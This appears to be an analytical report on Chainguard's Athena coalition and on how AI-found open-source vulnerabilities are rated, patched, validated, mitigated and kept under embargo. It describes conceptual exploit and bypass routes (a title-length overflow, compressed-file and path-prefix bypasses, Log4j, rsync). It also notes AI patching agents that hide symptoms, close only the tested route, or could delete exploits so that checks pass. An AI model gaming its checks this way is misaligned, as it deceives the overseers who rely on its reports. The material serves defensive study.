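According to Chainguard, 42% of the findings submitted by July were of high or critical severity. That would be about 16,800 out of 40,000. Chainguard did not say who assigned the ratings, which matters because models tend to rate flaws too highly. In May, Anthropic reported that human reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. The reviewers judged 90.6% of them to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

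If Athena's ratings came from models and held up equally well, the 16,800 would shrink to about 10,500, or 26% of all findings. This estimate is rough because members may have corrected the ratings before submitting their findings, and reviewers sometimes raise ratings as well as lower them. Members may also withhold minor flaws, which would increase the share of serious ones even if the ratings were accurate. In Anthropic's own search of open-source software, Mythos rated only 27% of the 23,019 candidates high or critical.

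Chainguard also reported that attackers could reach 86% of the flaws over a network. The figure probably describes the flaws in general, not how each company uses the software. The bank's loan application accepts documents from the internet, so a stranger can send the parsing library a malformed file. Another company might use the same version, with the same flaws, only to open files its own staff created on a computer with no outside connection, where a stranger on the internet couldn't reach it.

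Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) treats this as the most important distinction in its search process. When Cloudflare confirms a flaw in a shared library, it sends an agent to each program that uses the library to check whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw. Athena cannot easily do the same for all of a library's users, because most are not members and it has never seen their systems. The 86% is a reason to check for exposure, but it does not measure how many organisations are exposed.

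### Flaws that are dangerous together

Analysts usually rate a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker must log in first and how much damage could follow, and a formula turns the answers into a score. They normally score each flaw separately, which works well when one flaw is enough for an attack but badly when an attack depends on several.

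Suppose the toolkit in the bank's application has a flaw that reveals a little information about how the program is running. The information is useless by itself, so the flaw gets a low score. The parsing library has another flaw that an attacker can exploit only with that information, and it gets a medium score because the attack seems difficult. Together, the two flaws might let the attacker take over the application. The two projects have different maintainers, and each group could reasonably decide that its flaw can wait.

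Good human attackers have always combined small flaws, but doing so took rare skill and a lot of time. Cloudflare tested several models on its own code and found that others could spot many of the same bugs as Mythos, but usually didn't work out whether the bugs could be used together. Mythos could combine minor bugs that would normally sit in a backlog into one severe attack and write a working demonstration. Lorenc (2026) similarly wrote in *The hardest fork* in May that the worst findings he had seen combined a few dozen issues, chosen from thousands that ordinary scanning tools already report.

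Scoring every combination of flaws in advance is impractical, because a thousand minor flaws form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, nearly all of them harmless. A model can instead start with an attacker's goal and search for the flaws needed to reach it, much as a skilled person would.

Chainguard concludes that the 42% understates the danger. It may, but ratings that are too high would make it overstate the danger, and nobody can tell which error is larger without data on how many of Athena's minor flaws form part of a working attack. If, as Chainguard's argument implies, any minor flaw might be part of an attack, severity ratings give overworked volunteer maintainers much less help in deciding which fixes to postpone. A demonstrated combination of flaws is far more useful, because it identifies particular flaws that need attention now.

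Attacks that combine flaws also affect the counts. An attack that uses three flaws in three libraries could enter Athena as one finding or as three. Repairing one flaw may stop that attack, but the other two could still be used in new combinations, so a clearinghouse has reason to keep all three on its list. Cloudflare sets its search agents to report small flaws that might contribute to a larger attack, and accepts that this produces many more weak findings. Chainguard handles a library's findings in batches, so it doesn't have to guess which minor flaws an attacker will need, but it has to write and test many more changes to code that other people maintain.

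## How a fix is made and tested when the maintainers have none

After Chainguard confirms a batch of flaws in a library, it needs patches for them. Chainguard called writing a patch trivial in its August engineering post, since anyone can ask an AI model to fix a flaw and get back a plausible change to the code. Checking whether that change is correct is the hard part.

### Three jobs called patching

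"Patching" can mean adopting a version the maintainers have already fixed, backporting their fix to an older version, or writing a new fix for a flaw nobody has repaired.

Chainguard backports only changes that the maintainers have merged into their own project, so a backport can be checked against the maintainers' fix. For a new fix, nobody who knows the code has decided where the missing check belongs or what the program should do with bad input, and there is usually no test for the intended behavior.

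It is unclear how much of Athena's work is writing new fixes. Chainguard wrote in August that the "overwhelming majority" of these findings had no upstream change to backport, but a month earlier it had said that a large share of the flaws it handles were already fixed in the projects' latest code. Both statements could be true if many of the flaws disappeared when maintainers rewrote the code. A rewrite that removes a flaw from version 3 may depend on so many other changes that it can't be used as a patch for version 2, so Chainguard would still have to write its own. The company has not published how many of its patches follow a maintainer's fix, and they deserve much more trust if most of them do.

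### From exploit test to patch

Each patching job runs in its own isolated, disposable virtual machine, because it involves untrusted code and working exploits.

Suppose each file the bank's parsing library reads starts with the length of a title, followed by the title itself. The parser sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the title and copies in as many bytes as the file specifies, without checking that they fit. A 200-byte title would overwrite the next 136 bytes of memory, which hold other data. The mistake is in every version, including head, and nobody has a fix. Chainguard starts with version 2.6, which the bank runs.

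Chainguard first checks whether version 2.6 can be patched in place. Here it can, because the function that reads titles can already report an invalid file, so a fix needs only a few lines. If the function couldn't report errors, every program that uses the library might have to change too. The company says it sometimes has to admit that it can't patch something yet.

Next, Chainguard runs the project's existing tests on the unpatched code to get a baseline. Suppose 409 of 412 tests pass, and the other three fail because they depend on a website that has closed. Without the baseline, Chainguard might blame the patch for those three failures. Old software often won't build or pass its tests with modern tools, so getting a usable baseline can take a lot of work.

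Chainguard then writes an exploit test, which uses the flaw to do demonstrable harm. For the title bug, the test could store a known value just after the 64 bytes, give the parser a file with a 200-byte title and check whether the value has changed. The value changes on the unpatched build, which shows that the exploit works.

Chainguard waits until this point to write the patch, which makes the parser report an invalid file if the title is longer than 64 bytes. Chainguard then rebuilds the library and reruns the exploit and the tests. The exploit must fail, leaving the stored value intact, and the 409 tests that passed before must still pass. Chainguard rejects the patch if even one of them fails.

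The exploit test comes before the patch to avoid circular reasoning. An agent that had already written the length check might design a test around it, and the test would prove only that the check works as written. Running the same test on the unpatched and patched builds also means the patch is the only difference between the two runs.

Researchers have made this comparison stricter. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that also removes the patch and requires the exploit to work again, which helps rule out some other change as the reason it stopped. All 23 patches in its trial passed, but according to the paper, such a small sample does not measure whether patches are correct in general. An exploit can also fail because the program didn't build or the test timed out. The repair system in *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore records such runs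 as inconclusive, not as evidence that the patch works. It also prevents the agent that writes patches from editing the exploits, since the agent could otherwise easily stop an exploit from succeeding by deleting it.

An exploit test is worthwhile because a project's ordinary tests are a poor guide to security. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a Gemini Flash model write 319 patches for 64 known flaws in Java software, with one attempt per patch and no tools. Of these, 112 compiled and passed the projects' functional tests, but 33 of the 112 still left the program open to the known exploit.

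### Patches that pass but are still wrong

The patch for the title bug passes every test, but suppose the library also accepts compressed files. A different function unpacks the title from those and copies it into the same 64 bytes, again without checking the length. An attacker can then get around the patch by compressing the malicious file. The exploit test misses this because it uses an uncompressed file, and the old tests miss it because their compressed files all have short titles. A better patch would put the length check in code that both functions have to use.

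Fixes written by people can also leave a second route open to attackers. Iranmanesh and colleagues give the example of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could place files outside the user's chosen folder. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that each file's path began with the path of that folder. But the check compared only characters, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way, such as "target_EVIL" beside "target". The maintainers took more than nine years to close the gap. A maintainer's fix is a better guide than none, but for 40 of the 101 known flaws in their study, the researchers found at least one attack that seemed to still work after the official fix.

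A patch can also be too strict. If, under the specification for the bank's file format, programs should shorten long titles, a patch that rejects files with long titles will block valid loan documents. The old tests are unlikely to catch this mistake, because a project's tests tend to be thinnest around undiscovered flaws. A test with a long title would probably have exposed the original flaw years ago, so the flaw's survival suggests that nobody wrote one.

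*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real patch with this problem. In the programming language PHP, the range function lists the values between two endpoints, but certain mixtures of input types made it crash. An AI-written patch stopped the crash by raising an error unless both endpoints were text. The patch blocked the exploit and passed PHP's existing tests, but it also rejected legitimate combinations, such as the number 9.9 and the text "0", from which PHP is supposed to produce a list of numbers. The maintainers' own fix still produced these lists, and they added a test for this behaviour.

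Chainguard first tried to catch bad patches by using conventional code to check each stage's output against fixed rules. It found that the rules flagged harmless variations and missed important problems. For example, a rule requiring a patch to change the function where the crash occurred would accept the incomplete fix for the title bug and might reject the better one, which changes code elsewhere.

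Chainguard now relies mainly on adversarial review, in which AI judges look for faults in everything the pipeline produces before it can move to the next step. A reviewer checking for other code that writes to the same 64 bytes would find the compressed route. Fixed rules still play a small part, and no reviewer can overrule a failed test.

The experiment by Iranmanesh and colleagues is good evidence for this approach. One AI agent tried to write an exploit for each of the 101 flaws and succeeded for 99. Another agent wrote a patch that blocked the exploit, and the first agent then attacked the patched program. In 41 of the 99 cases it found another working exploit, although some may have been close variants of the original. The system added each new exploit to the list that the patch had to block, and attacked again for up to four rounds.

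The researchers tested the final patches on attacks that neither agent had seen. On average, the patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fix stops, compared with 78.1% for patches written in a single pass without any exploit. They also blocked 62.5% of the attacks that the official fix misses, compared with 42.1% for the single-pass patches. Most of the gain came from the repeated attacks. Starting with one exploit made no statistically detectable difference by itself. In one case it made the patch worse, because the agent closed only the route it had been shown, while an agent without the exploit closed several. The full process cost about $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for the single pass, which is cheap for a patch that thousands of companies might install.

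Adversarial review probably does more than the exploit test to make Chainguard's patches complete. But Chainguard has not said whether its reviewers attack the patched program or mostly read the code, or how long they keep trying. Even if they find no attack, a patch may still be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment on ordinary bug fixes in which a tool searched for inputs that would show 79 suspect patches to be wrong. It found such inputs for 39 of them, and the other 40 remained in doubt.

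Chainguard's system refers only the questions it can't resolve to a person. This makes sense because expert review is usually reliable but, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), takes too much work to keep up with modern backlogs. The weakness is that a person sees a flawed patch only if the system detects its own uncertainty. The bypassed patches in the experiment had passed their tests, with no sign of a problem in the results. Chainguard has not said what share of its patches a person reads.

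### Several flaws and several versions

A library often has more than one flaw, and the patches for them can interfere with each other. Suppose the parser also has a bug in how it handles authors' names. The patch for titles makes the parser stop when it finds one that is too long. The patch for names relies on a clean-up step at the end of the same function, which the parser skips if it stops early. Each patch passes its tests alone, but together they leave old data in memory. Two patches can also change the same lines in incompatible ways, or one can reintroduce a flaw that another had fixed.

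Chainguard compares this to Jenga, in which removing the wrong block brings down the tower. To avoid it, Chainguard collects all the findings it intends to fix in a package and writes the patches together, so that conflicts show up early. It also tries to remove the whole class of mistake, so that the next scan of the package will find nothing, whichever model runs it. For the parsing library, that might mean checking every length the parser reads from a file. This should help against second routes, but it also means changing more code, and each extra change could break something that the old tests don't cover.

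Chainguard then has to adapt the patch to older versions. A patch identifies the place to change by line numbers and the surrounding code, which change between releases. In version 2.1 of the parsing library, the function might be in another file and set aside only 32 bytes for the title. A check for 64 bytes would fit into the old code but still let an attacker write past the end of that space. Chainguard therefore repeats the procedure on every version, from the feasibility check to the exploit test.

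Most backports are simpler than this. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found 81% of backported patches needed only changes of location or naming. But *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) tested several tools on 45 cases that had both a working exploit and a developer's test, and the best tool stopped the exploit and passed the test in 36. Unlike Chainguard's system, the tools could not build the program, run the tests or try the exploit. The nine failures are still a good reason to test every version separately. The tools also started from a maintainer's fix. If Chainguard's original patch has a gap that its tests miss, even careful backporting will copy the gap to every version.

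If the maintainers publish their own fix after Chainguard's patch has passed testing, Chainguard will usually withdraw its patch, adopt theirs and test the package again, because it considers the maintainers' version more trustworthy. Its system therefore has to keep monitoring each project for new releases and corrected notices.

The version number shows which kind of repair a package contains. Chainguard adds "cgr" ("Chainguard remediated") and a number to the versions of its public backports. It uses "cgp" ("Chainguard private") for repairs it makes before disclosure, which go to Athena's members first. In Chainguard's example, 1.2.3-0.cgp.1 is the first private repair of version 1.2.3. Chainguard also publishes data that lets scanners recognise the repaired version, which they would otherwise report as vulnerable.

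Each repaired build comes with a list of its components and signed provenance, a tamper-evident record of where the software came from. These show which version Chainguard started from and which flaws it addressed, but the signature doesn't show that the patch works.

If a patch doesn't apply cleanly, Chainguard makes the whole build fail. With only a warning, an automated system could carry on and produce a package labelled as repaired that still contains the flaw. The bank would then be worse off than with an unpatched copy, because its scanner would report nothing left to fix.

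### What research has found about AI-written patches

The American defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), their systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source projects and patched 43. DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70, and some sources still use that figure. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each completed task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of these, all in Java projects.

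A later study shows that those totals, which made automatic patching look practical, depended heavily on how the patches were checked. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's general coding tool, Claude Code, and a simple AI patching agent on the same 63 planted flaws, using models from the time of the contest. The two agents produced 53 and 57 patches, respectively, that built, blocked the exploit and passed the projects' tests. Experts judged 20 of the 53 (38%) and 26 of the 57 (46%) to be wrong.

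The mistakes were similar to those in the title bug. Some patches closed only the route the exploit used. Others hid the symptom, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop could run instead of correcting it. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but miscoloured the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

The contest's two highest-scoring teams did better than the two agents. About 16% of the patches from Team Atlanta, the winner, were wrong, as were about 21% of those from Trail of Bits, which came second. The comparison is rough because the teams and the agents patched different sets of flaws. But Zhang and colleagues noticed that the more accurate systems tended to use several exploits, run the patched program on many unusual inputs or have an AI model review the patch. This also supports Chainguard's decision not to rely on a single exploit test.

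The models of early 2025 are long out of date, so it matters more whether better ones have solved the problem. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested three generations of Claude on 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked each patch against a known exploit, the project's old tests and the new tests that the maintainers had written for their own fix. The models never saw the new tests.

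| Model | Blocked the exploit | Passed the old tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The models improved, but even with Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that blocked the exploit failed the maintainers' new tests. Pass rates on the old tests hardly differed between models. In a separate set of 209 flaws, Yu and colleagues found that over 40% of the patches from three repair systems failed the new tests after blocking the exploit and passing the old ones. Those new tests don't exist for a flaw that no maintainer has fixed, so Chainguard can't use them to check its patches.

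A patch that fails a maintainer's test may still be secure. The PHP patch stopped the attack, and a company that never mixes numbers and text would not have noticed the difference. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a manual audit of 51 patches that had blocked an exploit. Of these, 17 were equivalent to the maintainers' repair, 17 broke something the program was supposed to do, and 17 stopped the reported fault without matching the full repair. A patch of this last kind might be good enough for a few weeks until the maintainers publish their own, but it is a poor permanent repair for an old version they will never update.

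The largest drop in success rates comes from *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 213 tasks in which the cause of the flaw lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent could not simply add a check at the point of the crash. The three best of 11 agents blocked the original exploit in more than 97% of tasks, but their success rates fell to between 75% and 82% when their patches were tested against several exploits. When the researchers also checked that the program still handled harmless input correctly, about half of the tasks counted as solved. The researchers chose the tasks for their difficulty, so the results probably understate how well the agents would do on an average flaw.

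On an older set of published flaws, Shen and colleagues found that a quarter of the agents' patches were extremely similar to the maintainers' real fixes, which suggests that the models reproduced some fixes from their training data. Models can't do this for a flaw that nobody has fixed, so results on published flaws may overstate how well they would patch Athena's zero-days.

The most widely reported figures are also the least reliable. In August, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that only 26% of patches from two leading models fixed the flaw without causing other problems. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* adds that 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw and 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved. The 6,080 patches covered only six flaws, so the averages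 depend heavily on which six the company chose. The figures also describe patches as the models wrote them, before any procedure like Chainguard's had removed the failures. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the grading system, by the paper's own account, missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. That is a serious fault, though missed defects would normally make patches look better than they are.

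The study's most useful result for Athena is that the models' success rate rose to 65% with correct guidance on how to fix the flaw and fell to 15.2% with wrong guidance. A member's finding usually includes a model's explanation of what went wrong. A working exploit shows that the flaw is real but not that the explanation is right, so Chainguard benefits from tracing the cause itself before it writes a patch.

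None of these studies tested Chainguard's system. It may well do better, since it combines several of the checks that helped in the experiments, may use stronger models and can withhold doubtful patches. Chainguard says it would rather ship fewer fixes and be able to stand behind them. But it has not published an error rate, and with more than 2,000 patches, even a 5% rate would mean about 100 faulty ones.

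Chainguard could measure the rate without revealing any secret flaws. When maintainers publish a fix for a flaw Athena has already patched, they often add a new test. Chainguard could run each of these tests on its earlier patch and report how many patches passed. This wouldn't cover old versions whose maintainers never publish a fix, but it is the same check that Yu, Le and their colleagues used.

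## Early builds and network protection for those who cannot patch

A tested patch protects only the organisations that have installed it, and Chainguard does not offer it to everyone at once. On Athena's website, Chainguard describes roughly this order:

| Who | What they get | When |
|---|---|---|
| Athena's members | Repaired builds, ready to install | For 30 days before disclosure |
| Security and platform partners | Details of the flaw, so that they can block attacks | Before disclosure |
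| Those partners' customers | Blocks on attacks that pass through the partner's product | Before disclosure, if the partner is ready |
| Other Chainguard Libraries customers | The members' patches | On disclosure day |
| Everyone else | Patch files for old versions, or a fix from the maintainers | On disclosure day, or whenever the maintainers release one |

A Libraries customer and an outsider may get the same repair on the same day, but the customer gets a finished build to install, while the outsider gets a patch file, which lists the lines to change. The outsider then has to apply the patch to the source code, rebuild the library and test the result. A bank's programmers can do this, but a small hospital that buys its software from a supplier usually has to wait for the supplier to do it.

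Even a finished build takes time to install. Qualys, a security company that joined Athena in July, studied how quickly more than 10,000 organisations fixed flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack. *When AI-Accelerated Discovery Outruns Patching, Exploitability Proof Decides What Gets Fixed First* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 63% of the critical flaws were still open after seven days in 2025, up from 56% in 2022, even though organisations closed 6.5 times as many flaws. If attackers can build an exploit within hours of disclosure, a 30-day head start is a large advantage.

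### Blocking an attack without changing the code

For everyone without an early build, Athena relies on mitigations other than patches. Its partners plan to use traffic rules, detection signatures and platform blocks. NIST, the US standards agency, already treats isolation and emergency mitigations as alternatives to patching in its guide for companies.

A traffic rule runs on a filter between the internet and an organisation's servers. For the title bug in the bank's parsing library, the filter would read the title length in each uploaded file and reject the file if that number is above 64. The parser is still vulnerable, but the malicious file never reaches it.

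A detection signature describes the traces an attack leaves, so that security software can recognise them. For example, a program that only reads loan documents doesn't need to open a command shell. If an attacker takes over the program and opens one, security software on the server can match that behaviour to the signature and end the process. By then the attack has already begun, and the software will end the process only if the bank has set it to block attacks as well as report them.

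A platform block removes something the attack needs. In 2021, attackers could send a server a line of text that made Log4j, the Java logging library, fetch malicious code from a computer they controlled. A hosting company that blocked its servers from connecting to unknown outside addresses would have stopped the usual form of this attack, however the attacker wrote the text.

These measures have drawbacks. Wiz, a cloud security company, lists several such measures for a flaw in GlassFish, a program that runs Java applications. Administrators can limit the management console to trusted addresses, filter out the character sequences that begin an attack, or switch off the vulnerable feature where they don't need it. The first could lock out an administrator working from home, and the second could reject harmless text that contains the same characters.

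### What a block can and cannot stop

Traffic rules work best when the attack arrives over the network and has to take a recognisable form, as with the long title. One rule may cover several flaws. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* says that rules the company wrote for two earlier flaws in React, a toolkit for building websites, already covered newer ones. Cloudflare still urged customers to update immediately.

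But a rule, like a patch, can block one route and leave another open. If the attacker compresses the file, the filter can't read the title length without unpacking it first. The filter also can't inspect a file that reaches the bank on a memory stick.

Some attacks produce no malicious traffic. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists one example, a flaw in rsync, a tool for copying files. An attacker who can already write to the server's shared folder waits until rsync has checked a directory, then replaces it with a link to somewhere else before rsync opens it. The switch happens on the server's own disk, where a network filter cannot block it. The flaw does not affect servers that keep the default setting, which confines rsync to its own part of the disk.

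Other attacks look like normal use. Suppose the loan application doesn't check who owns a form, so a customer can change 1041 to 1042 in a web address and read a stranger's form. The request is well formed, and nothing in it shows that form 1042 belongs to someone else, so a filter can't detect the attack. Only changing the application or switching off that page would reliably solve the problem.

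Partners may therefore be unable to block some flaws that attackers can reach over a network. CyCognito, a security company, describes two flaws in IBM's WebSphere application server that attackers can exploit remotely without logging in. IBM lists no workaround or mitigation for either, though somebody may still find one. Chainguard's 86% figure is the share of flaws that attackers can reach over a network, so it doesn't estimate how many its partners can stop.

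### How partners learn of a flaw

No partner can block everything, so Chainguard wants to tell each one only about the flaws it can mitigate. Under the procedure Chainguard described in July, a partner first submits a capability manifest, which lists the software it cares about, the kinds of flaw it can mitigate and how much notice it needs, with worked examples. Someone at Chainguard reviews every manifest by hand to confirm who the partner is and what it claims to cover before the partner receives any secret details.

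An automated routing filter then compares each flaw with all the manifests and determines which partners receive it and when. For instance, a company that filters web traffic might get the title bug five days before disclosure, while a company that protects individual servers might get that bug and the rsync flaw. Each partner accepts or declines what it receives, and Chainguard uses the responses to improve the routing. If a partner keeps declining flaws in file parsers, it probably claimed too much in its manifest.

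This design is sensible, and it also limits how many companies could leak a given flaw. But an acceptance only shows that a partner intends to act. To know whether the protection works, somebody has to run the exploit against the finished rule and check how many customers have it switched on. Zafran (2026), which also joined in July, offers to help by testing mitigations and reporting how quickly they take effect.

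The partners also do different jobs. Qualys mostly tells customers whether they are exposed. Its tool follows an attacker's path but replaces the harmful payload with a harmless one, such as a calculation whose answer the server could produce only if the injected code had run. This can spare a company an unnecessary emergency response, but somebody still has to act on a positive result.

It is not clear that the whole procedure has ever worked from start to finish. In July, Chainguard was still collecting manifests and building the routing. It planned the first real end-to-end run within a month and promised to report what broke. Athena's website listed eight updates by November 5, but none was presented as a report on that run. Cloudflare said at the launch that it was already blocking attacks on undisclosed flaws, which suggests that at least one partner can build such blocks. But this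 doesn't show that Athena has routed a finding to several partners and that they have used it to create a working block before disclosure.

The first public disclosures would have been a weak test anyway. Lorenc wrote in The Hacker News that Chainguard deliberately kept the first batch low-risk while the most dangerous findings remained under embargo.

### The water plant and the hospital

Chainguard's website says its partners protect organisations that can't patch quickly, such as a rural water plant or a hospital with one IT worker, with "no action required". It also says "everyone stays protected", whether or not they are members. In *Athena Coalition Aims to Keep AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Out of Customer-Facing Systems*, Willing (2026) reports that Lorenc wrote at the launch about blocking flaws for people who never knew there was anything to block.

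A hospital whose patient website already sits behind Cloudflare or Akamai can be protected without doing anything, if the company writes a good rule and turns it on for all its customers. But the hospital may keep its X-ray images on an internal server. An attacker who tricks a nurse into opening a malicious attachment can reach that server from the nurse's computer, without passing through the website's filter. A website filter also doesn't protect a water plant whose supplier connects directly to its control system. Athena's blocks don't protect organisations that use none of the partners' products.

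Even customers of a company that offers early builds or network protection may have to act themselves. On November 17, 2026, Oracle and the OpenJDK project disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in how Java decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. Malformed input could let an attacker take over a server without a password. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reported that two researchers at the security company Calif had discovered the flaw. Network traffic rules are suited to blocking the attack because it arrives in a recognisable form.

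CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) says the company released a rule 14 hours after disclosure. The rule was free, but CrowdSec's *Java4Shell virtual patch* (2026) called it a stopgap and told users to update Java first. Fastly's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* offered customers a similar rule and instructions for enabling it. Cloudflare, the only one of the three among Athena's named members, released six rules the next day. According to Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Cloudflare's notice, these rules recorded suspicious traffic by default instead of blocking it, because they might have caught legitimate requests. A hospital that kept the default would have had a record of the attack but no protection from those rules.

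This caution is reasonable, since a bad rule applied to every customer could shut patients out of thousands of hospital websites. It is also a good argument for Athena, because with a month's notice Cloudflare could have let the rules record traffic, corrected the false alarms and switched them to blocking by disclosure day.

The delay seems to have done little harm this time. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers were trying to exploit the flaw by November 19, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack. CrowdSec still saw no mass exploitation on November 30. Since CrowdSec also describes the flaw as hard to reproduce and exploit, the lack of mass exploitation is weak evidence that the traffic rules worked.

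### Would coordination have saved the lost month?

Lorenc's main historical example is Log4j. In Chainguard's post on clearinghouses, he blamed the month lost to Log4j on security teams duplicating each other's work, and wrote that coordinated protection would have ended the emergency before most of them woke up.

He is probably right about the jobs that one team can do for everyone, such as writing a traffic rule or rebuilding the library. But he also mentions finding "shaded" copies of a library, which are packed inside other software under altered names. An outside company can supply a better search tool, but the bank still has to search its own systems and ask its suppliers about theirs.

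The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, published a review of Log4j in July 2022 that supports only part of Lorenc's reading. One federal department told the board that it spent 33,000 hours on its response, which fits his description of an enormous manual effort. But the board also found that many organisations struggled because they didn't know where they were using Log4j, a problem that coordinating the day of disclosure would not have solved. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

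Prepared rules would also have needed more work, because attackers soon learned to disguise the malicious text so that it got past simple filters but Log4j still interpreted it. Early access might have exposed the gap in the first official patch while the flaw was still secret, or members might have installed that patch a month early and believed they were safe.

Organisations still had to search for hidden copies in 2026. After Java4Shell, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told them to look for copies of Java bundled inside other companies' applications, and large vendors such as Cisco, Red Hat and Siemens had to work out which of their products were affected. Athena could have shortened the Log4j response and made it less repetitive, but the response would still have taken time.

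### Is the head start fair?

A head start for the partners who write blocking rules is easy to defend, because those rules can protect people outside the coalition. Giving members a finished build while everyone else waits is harder to justify.

One argument is that members contribute vulnerability findings and early testing in return. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks had come to the company with vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix". If a bank kept such a finding to itself, no one else would get a warning or a patch. Lorenc argues that under Athena, one member's discovery leads to a fix for everyone. Members also try the patch first, so they may catch mistakes before it reaches anyone else.

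But the banks already have a strong reason to take part, since Chainguard fixes code they can't fix themselves. They might well submit their findings even if everyone received the fix on the same day. Chainguard has a commercial reason to offer early access, because it makes membership more attractive.

The extra month can help some outsiders and harm others, depending on whether a partner uses it to prepare protection for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a water plant would face a 10% chance of a successful attack between disclosure and the day it patches. Waiting 30 days adds a 1% chance that someone finds the flaw independently and attacks the plant first. If the plant uses a partner's product, and the partner spends the month preparing a rule that cuts the later risk to 8%, the plant's total risk falls to about 9%. If the plant uses no partner's product, its total risk rises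 to about 11%.

The 30-day head start may not harm outsiders if the maintainers need that time anyway to prepare their own release. This is often plausible for a zero-day, but less so for a silent fix, which is already in the public code. Withholding notice of a silent fix for 30 days so that members can install a private build does little for outsiders, unless partners need that time to prepare their blocks. Since a large share of Athena's findings are silent fixes, Chainguard should explain why these need the same head start as zero-days, or shorten it for them.

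The order of access is also somewhat backwards, because Athena's named members include some of the world's largest banks, which have big security teams, while the organisations that patch most slowly get the least time. In September, Lorenc asked whether operators that can't keep up with attackers should get a head start. He presented this as a job for governments and pointed to Gold Eagle, a US government program for receiving and patching vulnerabilities.

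Admitting the software suppliers of water plants and small hospitals would help more than admitting the plants and hospitals themselves. Most of them have no programmers to install a private build in the software they buy, and the embargo would be harder to keep if Chainguard had to vet thousands of them. A company that makes patient-record software for 300 small hospitals could prepare an update during the embargo and deliver it to all of them on disclosure day, and Chainguard would have to vet only that company.

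## Whether undisclosed flaws can be kept secret

An embargo protects people only if it is short, the insiders keep quiet and few others know about the flaw. If the secret gets out early, Athena's members still have their early builds, but everyone else is open to attack and hasn't been warned.

### Finding the same flaw twice

The Linux Foundation's Akrites also relies on confidentiality. When the foundation announced it, Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux news site LWN.net, argued on social media that a flaw is not secret if a language model can find it, and that treating it as secret might only delay the fix.

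One developer replied that Corbet's argument applied only to easy flaws. The developer wrote that once those are gone, even a frontier model needs careful guidance from someone who knows the project, and that otherwise it mostly produces minor improvements with no real effect on security. Another person wanted flaws kept private long enough for maintainers to look for similar mistakes. A third went further than Corbet and proposed publishing every flaw as soon as it is found, with a draft patch.

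Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, could let a stranger run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake on the same day, August 11. This supports Corbet's argument, but the coincidence is less surprising because Calif was auditing PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, so both teams had reason to search the same code that summer.

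Publishing the flaw immediately, in August, would still have been a bad idea, because attackers would have had more than two months to use it before anyone could install a repair. The PHP project released its repair on October 21, 71 days after the first report. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, explains that the main fix changed 390 files because code throughout PHP relied on the same unsafe assumption about running out of memory.

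But secrecy also makes a problem easier to postpone. A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of this one in 2024, and the security team, which worked by consensus, spent months unable to choose between several imperfect fixes. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". Secrecy was not the only reason, since nobody had a working exploit at the time, but public pressure might have shortened the delay.

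It is hard to tell how often people find the same flaw independently. In Chainguard's July post on clearinghouses, Lorenc wrote that the findings "barely overlap", even though they are concentrated in the same few dozen libraries. Torvalds's complaint in May about duplicate reports to the Linux kernel's private security list suggests more overlap. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes his advice to people who find a bug with AI tools: "the chances are somebody else found it too". According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers often report such a bug on the same day.

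Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, had described the same change in an April comment quoted by Willison (2026). Two years earlier, the kernel security list received two or three reports a week. By 2026 it received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Duplicate reports, which the list had never received before, arrived daily.

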